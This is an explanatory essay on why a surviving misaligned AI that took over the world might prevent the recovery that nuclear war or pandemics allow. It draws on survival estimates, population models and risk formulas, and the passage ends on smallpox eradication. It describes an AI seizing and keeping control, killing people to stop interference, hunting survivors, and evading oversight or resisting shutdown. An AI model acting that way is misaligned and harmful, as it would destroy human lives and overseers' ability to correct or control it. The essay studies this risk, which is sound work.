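# Why a surviving misaligned AI could prevent the recovery that other catastrophes allow

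## What counts as recovery, and what is the argument?

Most of the disasters people list as threats to civilisation eventually end. A nuclear war ends when the missiles run out or the governments firing them fall, and a pandemic ends when it runs short of people to infect. The aftermath may be terrible for a long time, with hunger, lawlessness and the loss of skills that took generations to build, but nothing is left that works to destroy the crops survivors plant or the power stations they repair.

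A takeover by an AI system might differ on this point. *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, an article in AISafety.info's introductory series on AI safety, argues that an AI that took control of the world for its own purposes would keep and use that control. People would then have to rebuild while the AI that defeated them was still in power. If that is right, the death toll is a poor measure of how bad a takeover is, and whether people could ever recover matters more.

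### Takeover, collapse and recovery

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extra resources and continued operation can be useful to a system whatever its final goal, so it may hold on to both without anything like hatred of humans. An adversary here is an agent whose actions keep working against people.

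In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans. Policy documents more often speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that phrase for cases where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people who use the phrase usually have in mind a takeover by capable, misaligned systems, although humans could lose control in other ways.

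The "or" in that definition matters because a world where people can still regain control, however difficult that is, can recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for responding to such incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, and could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, lasting indefinitely.

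Collapse is the loss of most of civilisation's population, industry or institutions, with some people still alive. Recovery is the return of a self-governing civilisation with roughly today's technology or better. A society that regains the steam engine but advances no further has not recovered, and neither has one with advanced technology whose people have no say in how it is run. Sienicki and Sienicki set a looser standard on technology, requiring survivors to restore only the capacities that a viable human future needs, not present institutions or machines. They also separate how long a collapse lasts from whether people can reverse it. A civilisation may still recover after several centuries of misery. Failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery will never come, so anyone who claims it never will has to explain what would keep preventing it.

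An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have held, by extinction or otherwise. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) divided global risks into "endurable" ones, which humanity can recover from or find ways to cope with, and "terminal" ones, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple it. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade would be horrible but endurable. His examples of terminal outcomes for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence as well as death.

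Three different outcomes can count as existential catastrophes. The first is extinction. The second is collapse without recovery, where people survive, perhaps for a very long time, in conditions they never escape. The third is survival without control, where people may be numerous and even prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over the direction of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating these outcomes because each needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI could wreck the world economy, for example, does not show that it could find and kill every islander and herder. An AI might also take control without any great disaster, if people handed over one decision after another and then found that they could not take them back.

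If anyone survives a catastrophe, it is hard to establish that the loss is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks certain to last. Someone living shortly afterwards could not be sure that it would. If an "existential catastrophe" is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, that person cannot yet know whether one has happened. Greaves therefore considers defining the term by expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. A takeover could then count as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happened, even if it left a small chance of escape. The choice of definition matters because critics of the argument sometimes treat any chance of escape as a refutation.

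### Parfit's comparison

A war that killed billions would be an almost unimaginable disaster whether or not the survivors rebuilt. The argument for still giving recovery so much weight usually starts with a passage from *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the second and third is "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he supposes that most people believe the reverse.

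The reason is the length of the future. Parfit says the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years were a single day, five thousand years of civilisation would last about four-tenths of a second. Parfit expects two groups with little else in common to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would mourn the loss of all the happy lives that could have followed. People who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world than about total happiness would mourn the loss of future achievements in those areas.

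Parfit assumes, without saying so, that the survivors can rebuild. One per cent of today's population is about eighty million people. A war that spares them is so much better than one that kills everyone because their descendants could have the long future that would otherwise be lost. If they could never rebuild, most of that difference would disappear. Greaves's list of existential catastrophes without extinction includes this case, in which a nuclear war or pandemic leaves people at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. The speed of rebuilding hardly matters on Parfit's reckoning, since a delay of ten thousand years would use up a thousandth of one per cent of the billion years.

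An AI takeover that killed 99% of people and kept the rest from ever rebuilding would kill as many people as the war in Parfit's middle case, but the future would lose almost as much as in the war that kills everyone. A takeover that killed nobody might also be almost as great a loss, at least for someone who cares most about humanity's own progress towards a just world. A utilitarian would first want to know how many people were living under the AI, and how well.

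How much recovery matters depends partly on what one thinks makes the future valuable. Greaves notes that the large gap follows naturally if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly on "person-affecting" views, roughly those that tie good and bad to effects on particular people. One can also share Parfit's verdict without counting on progress. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, suggests that human beings make the world far richer because of how deeply they can care for and wrong one another, even if they achieve nothing new. If so, survivors who never rebuilt would still keep a good part of what matters.

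Recoverability also affects how much caution makes sense. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is hard to defend as a general policy. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, maximin picks an option worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5. John Rawls defended the rule only for special cases, in which probabilities are very insecure, the safe option is good enough, and the alternatives include outcomes that nobody could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that maximin is especially unreasonable where people will get later chances to recoup their losses and choose again. A permanent takeover would remove those chances, which is one reason to count it as an outcome that nobody could accept. The case for maximin would still be unsettled, because people who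 expect great benefits from AI may not find the safe option good enough.

### The argument in five premises

AISafety.info grants that pandemics, environmental disasters and nuclear wars could kill billions, but expects them to leave enough of civilisation alive to recover. A takeover, on its account, would pit humanity against something that "continues to optimize the world for its own ends long-term". Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

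1. Humanity would probably recover from most other global disasters, so long as some people survived.
2. An AI takeover leaves an agent in control of the world, and that agent's goals do not include human recovery.
3. The agent lasts for as long as there is anyone, or anything, that could start civilisation again.
4. It has both a reason to block rebuilding and the means to do it.
5. No route to recovery escapes it.

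If all five hold, a takeover is permanent in a way that most other disasters are not.

The claim that humanity usually recovers from catastrophes only provides a contrast with an AI takeover. The evidence on whether civilisation could rebuild after a nuclear war or a pandemic is indirect. If civilisation could not rebuild, those catastrophes would be permanent too, but a takeover would be no less permanent.

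An AI that gained control of the world wouldn't necessarily keep it forever, since it could break down or lose to a rival. The next two premises are therefore separate, though AISafety.info combines them by treating permanent control as an "inherent feature" of a takeover by an AI with long-term purposes. Premise 2 concerns what changes when the cause of a disaster is an agent that remains afterwards. Premise 3 is about whether this particular agent would last long enough to prevent recovery, which depends on who survives. If a few thousand people are in hiding, it has to find them or outlast their descendants. If nobody is left, it only has to outlast the time another species would need to evolve the intelligence to build a civilisation.

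The main reason AISafety.info gives for an AI to block rebuilding (premise 4) is that humans would be a threat, because they might build another powerful AI to compete with it. The article concedes that people may no longer be a threat in the later stages of a takeover, but replies that they would then be extremely easy to kill. That doesn't explain why the AI would want to kill them. AISafety.info also has an argument that doesn't require a motive to harm people: an advanced AI civilisation might capture the sun's energy, alter the atmosphere or use the Earth's surface for building material, and people would die as a side effect. A misaligned AI might therefore keep survivors from rebuilding either through deliberate suppression or through enormous projects carried out with indifference to them, and whether it would do so and what that would take are separate questions in each case.

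Premise 5 is the most demanding, because a single exception would make it false. The exception might be a group of people in a refuge or on a remote island who outlast the AI, an archive of knowledge that someone later finds and can use, or a newly evolved species that starts from nothing. Detailed proposals or estimates exist for each of these, but they were mostly developed for disasters in which nothing searches for survivors.

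Together, the five premises imply that the outcome would be permanent, but an existential catastrophe also requires the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves points out that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient, or go on to create beings whose lives go well. According to AISafety.info, it would take a coincidence for a misaligned AI's civilisation to turn out that way. The value of an AI civilisation, or of human lives under one, is therefore a separate dispute, and someone could accept all five premises and still deny that the loss is total.

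The argument does not need its premises to be certain. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple way to see this. Let p be the probability of some catastrophe, and let Q be the probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The existential risk that comes by way of that catastrophe is then

p × (1 − Q).

They give no estimates, so the figures here are invented. A nuclear war with a 10% chance of happening and a 95% chance of recovery adds 0.5% to the risk of a catastrophe without recovery. A takeover with a 2% chance of happening and a 5% chance of recovery adds 1.9%, nearly four times as much. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are reasons to think that Q, the chance of recovery, is low after a takeover, and premise 1 is the claim that Q is high after most other disasters. An objection that raised the takeover's Q from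 5% to 20% would reduce its contribution to 1.6%, still more than three times that of the war. To remove the difference, a critic would have to show that recovery from a takeover is about as likely as recovery from a war, or that recovery from a war is much less likely than most people assume.

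## Could civilisation rebuild after a nuclear war or a pandemic?

The claim that humanity would probably recover from most other global disasters depends on some people surviving and continuing to have children, and on their descendants rebuilding something like today's technology. Most of the available evidence is about survival, and readers can easily mistake a reassuring result about survival for one about recovery.

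In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that civilisation would probably recover from even very severe catastrophes short of extinction. If 99.9% of people died, leaving about eight million, he would put the chance of eventually regaining today's technological level at well over 95%. Part of the reason is that New Zealand, some other islands and parts of South America would probably escape the direct strikes and the worst of the cold in a nuclear war, and a pathogen would have trouble reaching the most isolated groups. So many people also have the most basic skills, such as growing food on a small plot, that only an extraordinarily thorough catastrophe would wipe those skills out. The estimate covers only technology, so a rebuilt world under a permanent tyranny would still count as a recovery.

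The researcher Carl Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agrees that a war fought with current arsenals is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. Elsewhere, Shulman has pointed out that if 99% of people died, the survivors would number about 78 million, more than the population of the Roman Empire. They would know about crop rotation and the mouldboard plough, which turns the soil over, and would have the leftover supplies of a rich civilisation.

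### Would anyone survive?

Luisa Rodriguez made the most detailed attempt to answer this, using three hypothetical catastrophes. In the first, a pandemic kills half the world's population but leaves buildings, roads and the climate unchanged. In the second, a nuclear war and the winter that follows it kill 90%. In the third, a war with both nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people. Rodriguez judged extinction within about a generation to be exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third. Her best guess is that the odds of extinction pass 50% when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

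Survivors would begin with what Rodriguez calls a grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. They could live on the supplies left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. How long this lasted would depend mainly on how many people shared the supplies. For a population in the billions, she estimated several months to a year. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, record a much shorter estimate from her for the same pandemic, with grain stocks lasting a week or two, so the figures are very rough. With 800,000 survivors, the food would spoil before they could finish it.

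Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez assumes that at least a tenth of them could carry on. She still expects a terrible period of hunger and fighting, which in the pandemic case might reduce four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million if industrial systems failed everywhere. One commenter on her article thought this far too gloomy, arguing that half the population needs half the food and can keep the better half of the farmland and power stations. The commenter added that people could do without luxuries such as meat, which take up much of modern agriculture, and that the Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another commenter replied that workers afraid of infection might stay away from power and water plants and that soldiers could not feasibly replace them, though neither commenter expected extinction.

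The main argument against extinction is that so many separate things would have to go wrong. Suppose the survivors live in *n* scattered groups, each with a probability *f* of dying out, and the fate of one group has no bearing on the fate of another. The probability that every group dies out is then *f* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *f*ⁿ. For 800,000 survivors, Rodriguez gives results like these:

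| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that a given group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 99% | about 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 99% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 90% | about 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 99% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 80% | 17% |

She regards 90% as the highest reasonable failure rate for groups of 10,000, and 80% for groups of 100,000.

In this table, at a failure rate of 99%, the same 800,000 people become much safer merely by splitting into smaller groups, which is odd because small groups are surely more fragile. One fix is to make a group's chance of lasting proportional to its size, at an invented rate of one in ten thousand per member. A band of ten then has a 0.1% chance. With 80,000 such bands, some would still almost certainly last. With only 800 bands, or 8,000 people in all, the chance that every band dies out is about 45%, which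 is not far from where Rodriguez puts the turning point.

The assumption of independence is harder to repair. A nuclear winter would affect everyone at once, and if only one region stayed habitable, a single drought or epidemic there could reach all the survivors. Rodriguez acknowledges that any such correlation makes the true risk higher than the calculation suggests. She also says that little time went into each part of the work, with two or three hours spent on radiation and about an hour on whether scattered groups would find one another. The calculation shows how pessimistic someone has to be to expect extinction, but not whether that pessimism is justified.

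Surprisingly few survivors would be enough, genetically, to rebuild a population. A population that is too small loses genetic variety, and harmful inherited conditions become more common. Estimates of the minimum viable population, the smallest that can avoid this, run from about 100 to 1,000 people. A population below the minimum would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez cites research tracing today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews to a population of about 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of Tay-Sachs disease, cystic fibrosis and some cancers, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

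That example is good evidence that 350 founders can carry enough genetic variety, but it is weak evidence about anything else, because the founders lived in medieval societies with farms, markets and millions of neighbours. There is also a selection effect, because small groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. For survivors of a catastrophe, the practical difficulty might be finding other people at all. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the Earth's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find the next one. Rodriguez expects roads, rivers and abandoned cities to bring people together sooner than chance would, unless fear of disease kept them apart for decades.

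### How earlier populations recovered

Archaeologists can study actual population declines, although on a smaller scale. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. Prehistoric societies kept no census, so the researchers used radiocarbon dates. If a region has many dated remains from one century and few from the next, human activity there probably fell. The researchers added up all the dates, each with its margin of uncertainty, to produce a curve of relative population. They counted a downturn wherever this curve dropped significantly below expected growth, and found 154.

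The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's press release about the research, *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* (2024), lists volcanic eruptions, warfare, colonialism and a drying climate as causes. In 65 of the 154 cases, the evidence pointed to no clear cause.

The median downturn lasted 98 years, while 29 went on for more than five centuries. In about a third of cases, activity fell by more than half. To measure recovery, Riris and colleagues took the height of the curve at the start of the downturn (*b*), at its lowest point (*x*) and at its end (*e*), and calculated

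resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1.

A population that is back at its starting level by the end of the downturn scores 1, and one still at its lowest point scores 0. The median score was 0.64. By the formula, this means a typical population had regained about 78% of what it had lost by the end of the downturn. But 86% of downturns ended with the curve still below its starting level, and a new downturn often interrupted the rest of the recovery.

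Only the frequency of downturns consistently predicted how well a population did. Populations that had downturns more often lost less in each one and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had them more often than most other groups, and Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may have increased their ability to adapt. They add that several mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

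These results support the claim that human populations usually grow back, but they are weaker evidence about recovery from an industrial collapse. The prehistoric downturns were regional, so people from elsewhere could move into emptied areas, and a count of radiocarbon dates cannot distinguish newcomers from the descendants of survivors. After a global catastrophe there might be no unaffected neighbours. The downturns also tended to unfold over generations, whereas a power grid can fail in a day. The populations that recovered lived by farming, herding or foraging, and none of them had to restart a chemical industry. If frequent shocks make societies resilient, rich countries with little recent experience of hunger might even do worse than the prehistoric record suggests.

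Hiroshima's recovery offers evidence about how quickly a modern city can get its machinery working again, though on a far smaller scale than a global catastrophe. The atomic bomb destroyed or badly damaged about 90% of the city's buildings, and Wiblin and Harris report that Rodriguez was surprised by how fast services came back. Some trains ran on the second day, water pumps worked again within days, and the homes still standing had electricity within about a month. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan for spare parts, engineers and food, which would not be possible if every city were in the same condition.

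### From survival to industry

The population might not take long to recover. In the 1960s the world's population grew at about 2.2% a year, its fastest rate on record. Wiblin and Harris quote Rodriguez's calculation that this rate would produce nearly a tenfold increase in a century, enough to replace a loss of 90%. At the slower rate she assumes for an agricultural society, the same increase would take about 240 years. That implies growth of nearly 1% a year, which is fast for people without modern medicine. At 0.1% a year, a tenfold increase would take 2,300 years, and growing from 800,000 people to eight billion would take more than 9,000 years, which is still a tiny part of the future Parfit had in mind.

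Regaining technology is less certain, because it can't be calculated from compound growth. Rodriguez's best guess, in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, is that it would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. People took far longer to get from the first farms to the first factories, but survivors would know that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible, and they would have examples to take apart. 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, opens with a similar point from Dartnell. He argues that many useful inventions make sense as soon as someone explains them, so a society that has the explanation could skip hundreds of years of trial and error.

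People can know that something is possible and still lack the skill to do it. Rodriguez discusses European expeditions that died of hunger and disease in places where local people were living well. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died slowly in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. To see whether books could have helped, she searched a popular survival handbook for the techniques such expeditions had lacked, and found most of them or close substitutes. This is a reasonable test of whether the information exists, but people who have only read about seal hunting may still be unable to catch a seal.

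Survivors would also have to piece together industrial skills. No single person knows how to run a power grid. The knowledge is spread across many workers and manuals, so it doesn't depend on any one person, but survivors would have to gather it. Rodriguez tried to find trades that were both essential and rare enough to vanish. Wiblin and Harris report that, by a simple count, plenty of people with chemistry doctorates would survive a 99% death toll, and that she thinks whole specialisms are likely to be lost only at around 99.99%. Small populations can also lose skills gradually. Most pupils turn out worse than their teacher, so a craft needs enough pupils for at least one to match or surpass the teacher. Otherwise each generation learns a slightly poorer version. Rodriguez's example is a group of Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats and could no longer leave. Written records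 could slow this loss while they remained readable.

Industrialisation began with coal that miners could reach using fairly simple equipment, and people have already burned much of it. The remaining coal is often deeper, and reaching it takes machinery that depends on an industrial economy. A second industrial revolution might therefore stall at a stage that the first one passed easily, and each further collapse would leave less easily reached coal for the next attempt.

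A smaller population would at least have more of the remaining fuel per person, and it would not have to mine much metal, because earlier generations have left enormous amounts in buildings and vehicles. Water power would also still be available. During the war in Bosnia, according to Wiblin and Harris, people put car engines into rivers to generate electricity. Dartnell expects a rebooted civilisation to develop along different lines from the original, and one of the interviews in the 80,000 Hours collection is about how it might manage without much coal or oil. But nobody has ever industrialised that way, and a steel industry would need far more power than improvised generators could supply. The shortage of fuel seems the hardest to dismiss of the reasons to doubt MacAskill's 95%, since neither archaeology nor population arithmetic bears on it. It is mostly a reason to expect a slow recovery,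 unless there is some stage that people cannot get past without easily mined coal.

### Obstacles that do not respond

Nuclear winter is the obstacle most likely to kill people who survived the bombs. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and the models that Rodriguez cites for a war between the United States and Russia show temperatures falling by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. The cooling would last one to ten years. Ordinary farming would be impossible in most of the north. It might continue in New Zealand, Australia and perhaps parts of South America and Central Africa, although refugees could overwhelm those places. Some cold-tolerant crops could grow in the tropics during such a winter, but farmers mostly plant them far away, so someone would have to move the seed.

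Fallout is also worst at the beginning. According to 1980s research that Rodriguez cites, a 10,000-megaton war would cover about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land with enough fallout to kill any adult there. Scaling that down to the roughly 2,500 megatons in the American and Russian arsenals gives 7.5%. Abandoned nuclear reactors might add to the contamination if their cooling systems failed. Because people live close together, even 7.5% of the land could be home to an enormous number of them, but most of the planet would remain outside the lethal areas, which would shrink as the radiation decayed.

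An engineered pathogen might last longer. It could persist in animals after it had run out of people to infect, and return whenever survivors formed larger settlements. Unlike cold or radiation, it could also evolve, but natural selection favours strains that spread and would not direct them at a village because it had repaired a generator. Survivors could still quarantine newcomers, avoid infected animals and eventually make vaccines.

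A second disaster could strike before people had recovered from the first. Wiblin and Harris raise the possibility that humanity might stay stuck at a low level of technology for thousands of years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano wiped it out. Rodriguez answers that people survived for between 100,000 and a million years, mostly as hunter-gatherers, so the natural rate of extinction must be low. Even at a rate of one extinction per 100,000 years, the risk during a 2,000-year recovery would be about 2%.

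War among survivors is harder to rule out as a barrier to recovery than an asteroid. Commenters on Rodriguez's article doubted that fighting would stop once there was enough food for everyone, because people also fight for power, for revenge, or out of fear that the other side will strike first. Some groups might regain the use of nuclear or biological weapons well before they restored law and order. Human enemies adapt to what their victims do, but they also need food, shelter and tools. Recovery would be impossible only if every group failed, because a group that won and built an industrial society would have rebuilt civilisation, however unpleasant the result.

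Apart from these rivals, the obstacles are passive: they do not change in response to what survivors do. A nuclear winter does not get colder when someone finds a way to grow potatoes in it, and an empty coal seam does not stop anyone from building a water wheel. If a hundred communities try to restart a foundry and 99 fail, the last can succeed and teach the rest, and a method that works one year will usually work the next. Conditions also improve with time as smoke clears, radiation decays and populations grow. Much of the case for recovery depends on the obstacles being passive. For example, treating each group's fate as independent makes sense only if nothing is hunting for the surviving groups.

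Shulman notes that the world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War, and warns that a future war could combine such arsenals with pandemic bioweapons and swarms of drones that might kill survivors in bunkers. Drones that kept hunting people after their makers died would actively obstruct recovery.

### Facing the dangerous period again

If survivors do rebuild, they will sooner or later regain the technologies that made the old world dangerous, including advanced AI. In a later essay, MacAskill calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill again each time it rolls back down.

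MacAskill considers a case in which civilisation gets through the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without an existential catastrophe. A war, a pandemic or some other disaster, perhaps a failed AI takeover, then causes a catastrophic setback, which he defines as a return to the technological level of at least a hundred years earlier. People have to develop superintelligence again, probably without most of what their predecessors learned about making it safe. A war before superintelligence would instead postpone the danger of developing it for the first time, though people might then face that danger in worse conditions.

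In the model, *p* is the probability that a single run through the dangerous period ends in existential catastrophe, and *q* is the probability that a civilisation that avoids this then suffers a setback. If neither happens, civilisation is safe for good. *E* is the probability that the process eventually ends in existential catastrophe, however many runs it takes.

On the first run, catastrophe comes with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)*q* there is a setback instead, and civilisation is back where it started, with the same probability *E* of eventual catastrophe as before. So

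*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*.

Collecting the terms in *E* gives *E*(1 − (1 − *p*)*q*) = *p*, and therefore

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* and *q* are both 0.1, the possibility of setbacks raises the total risk from 10% to about 11% (*E* = 0.1 / 0.91). Almost all of the increase comes from the first rerun, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The total risk rises further as setbacks become more likely, reaching about 18% when *q* is 0.5.

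The effect looks larger for a disaster that is unlikely to kill everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war sets civilisation back after superintelligence arrives, and a 10% risk of existential catastrophe as civilisation redevelops. Multiplying the two gives an indirect risk of 0.5%, five times Ord's estimate of the direct risk.

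The model in MacAskill's essay treats the AI risk in each run as independent. He accepted as a key point the objection that much of the uncertainty may instead be about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which would be the same in every run. If it is easier than people feared, a civilisation that has managed it once will probably manage it again, and the AI risk, *p*, should be lower for the second run. MacAskill still suspects that the rerun would be riskier, because he thinks present society is handling the problem unusually well, though by what he calls a low standard. With a first-run AI risk of 5%, a rerun risk of 20% and a 10% chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk is about 2%.

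The model also assumes that people always recover from a setback. It is easy to relax this. Let *r* be the chance that they do, and count a failure to recover as an existential catastrophe. The equation becomes

*E* = (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *r*)) / (1 − (1 − *p*)*qr*).

With *p* and *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 95%, *E* is about 11.4%. If *r* were 50%, *E* would be about 15.2%. Serious doubts about fossil fuels or lost skills would therefore make setbacks look considerably worse, though not as bad as a catastrophe that allows no recovery.

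In this model, civilisation can recover from a setback but never from an existential catastrophe. An AI takeover that prevents recovery is an existential catastrophe by definition, so the model cannot be evidence that a takeover would prevent recovery. Someone who thinks people could recover from a takeover would need to add that possibility to the model.

Sisyphus risk narrows the gap between a war and a takeover. In the earlier invented example, the war added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of permanent loss and the takeover added 1.9. If the war came after a safe transition to superintelligence, and the rebuilt civilisation then faced a new 10% risk of permanent loss, the war's contribution would rise to about 1.45 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of that would come from the new risk, which includes the risk of a takeover.

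## What changes when the cause of the disaster is an agent that remains?

The obstacles left by a war or a pandemic mostly do not react to what survivors do, but an AI that caused a disaster and kept running might. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to work out how much difference that makes. It argues that few of the things that harm people could kill everyone, because a threat would have to get past three separate defences to do so.

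### Three layers of defence

Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps it from becoming global, as when quarantine contains an outbreak. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, and it comes largely from how people already live. They are spread all over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years' worth of stored food.

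Let *c* be the probability that a threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that threat is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *c* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5. For a disaster that leaves survivors alone, *e* might be 0.01, which makes *p* 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If an adversary went after the survivors and raised *e* to 0.8, *p* would be 0.04, or one in 25. The disaster is equally likely to start and to spread in both cases, so this eightyfold increase comes entirely from what happens to the survivors.

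Halving any one of the three numbers halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of them people could halve most often with the money available, and warn that a number close to 100% may be hard to halve. For example, hardly anything could keep the damage local once a large asteroid has hit, so the money should go into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For a takeover with *e* at 0.8, halving *e* would mean raising the survivors' chances from 20% to 60% against an opponent working to lower them. On these figures, money seems better spent on prevention and early response, unless someone finds a cheap way to protect survivors.

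### How a catastrophe reaches everyone

A catastrophe can cause extinction by killing everyone directly or by leaving survivors who later die out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three direct routes (ubiquity, vector and agency) and two indirect ones (habitat and capability).

| Class | How it leads to extinction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be | A deadly toxin spreads through the whole atmosphere |
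| Vector | People carry it with them to wherever they live | A lethal pandemic has a long incubation period |
| Agency | An actor deliberately tries to reach everyone | An AI kills people to stop them interfering |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Dust from an asteroid stops farming for many years |
| Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs to survive | A collapsed civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster finishes it off |

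A disaster that took none of the three direct routes could reach every group of people only by an extraordinary coincidence, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside as too unlikely. The same weapon can fall into more than one class. A nuclear war is a habitat risk if everyone starves in the winter that follows. It is also a capability risk if people survive the winter but never rebuild, and eventually die in a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided.

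They class a hostile AI as an agency risk. In their example, which they call speculative, an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere with its objectives. Whether an AI would have such a motive is a separate question. Agency matters for resilience because a deliberate actor can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. A pandemic would miss a submarine crew that was at sea when it began, but an actor that knew about the submarine could wait for it to come back.

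An AI could also kill everyone without hunting down survivors. A small RAND team led by the scientist Michael Vermeer began with the hypothesis that they could describe no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports that even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. But a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, could leave humans nowhere to live. In the table's terms, this is a habitat risk even if an AI planned it, and so is an enormous construction project that ruins the climate as a side effect.

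In the team's pandemic scenario, a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would still have to infect or kill them. Vermeer concludes that full extinction would take follow-up actions by an AI able to carry on without human support. The strong argument that people are too numerous and too scattered for a single event to wipe out is therefore much weaker when the threat is an agent with plenty of time. In the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND, one participant argues that there would be "no hurry", because an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This assumes that the AI stays in control, which needs separate evidence.

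The factor *e* leaves out survivors who can never recover, since Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure only extinction and put other permanent losses of humanity's potential outside the scope of their work. Suppose a global takeover has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a 60% chance of leaving people alive but permanently preventing them from rebuilding. Then *e* is 0.2 and, with the same *c* and *g* as before, the probability of extinction is 0.01, while the probability of extinction or blocked recovery is 0.04. Capability risks cover part of the difference, since people who never recover may eventually die out, but a calculation that stops at the year 2100 would count them as survivors. The formula from Sienicki and Sienicki covers both outcomes. Its probability of catastrophe corresponds to *c* × *g*, and 1 − Q would be 0.8 in this example.

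### Searching and adapting

Unlike a nuclear winter, an agent that remains can search for survivors, adapt to their defenses, and keep trying after its first attempt fails. A threat can have some of these abilities without the others. A minefield stays dangerous for decades but neither searches nor adapts, while a raiding army may do both but then leave.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

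The closest real examples of persistent adversaries are people, who have tried to wipe out several diseases and have cleared rats, goats and other animals from hundreds of islands to protect native wildlife. The smallpox campaign succeeded partly through searching. In India, reports of new cases usually reached the vaccination teams too late to contain an outbreak. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) explains that 130,000 health workers so searched whole states in ten-day rounds, visiting every village and eventually every house. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases where nobody had reported any. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

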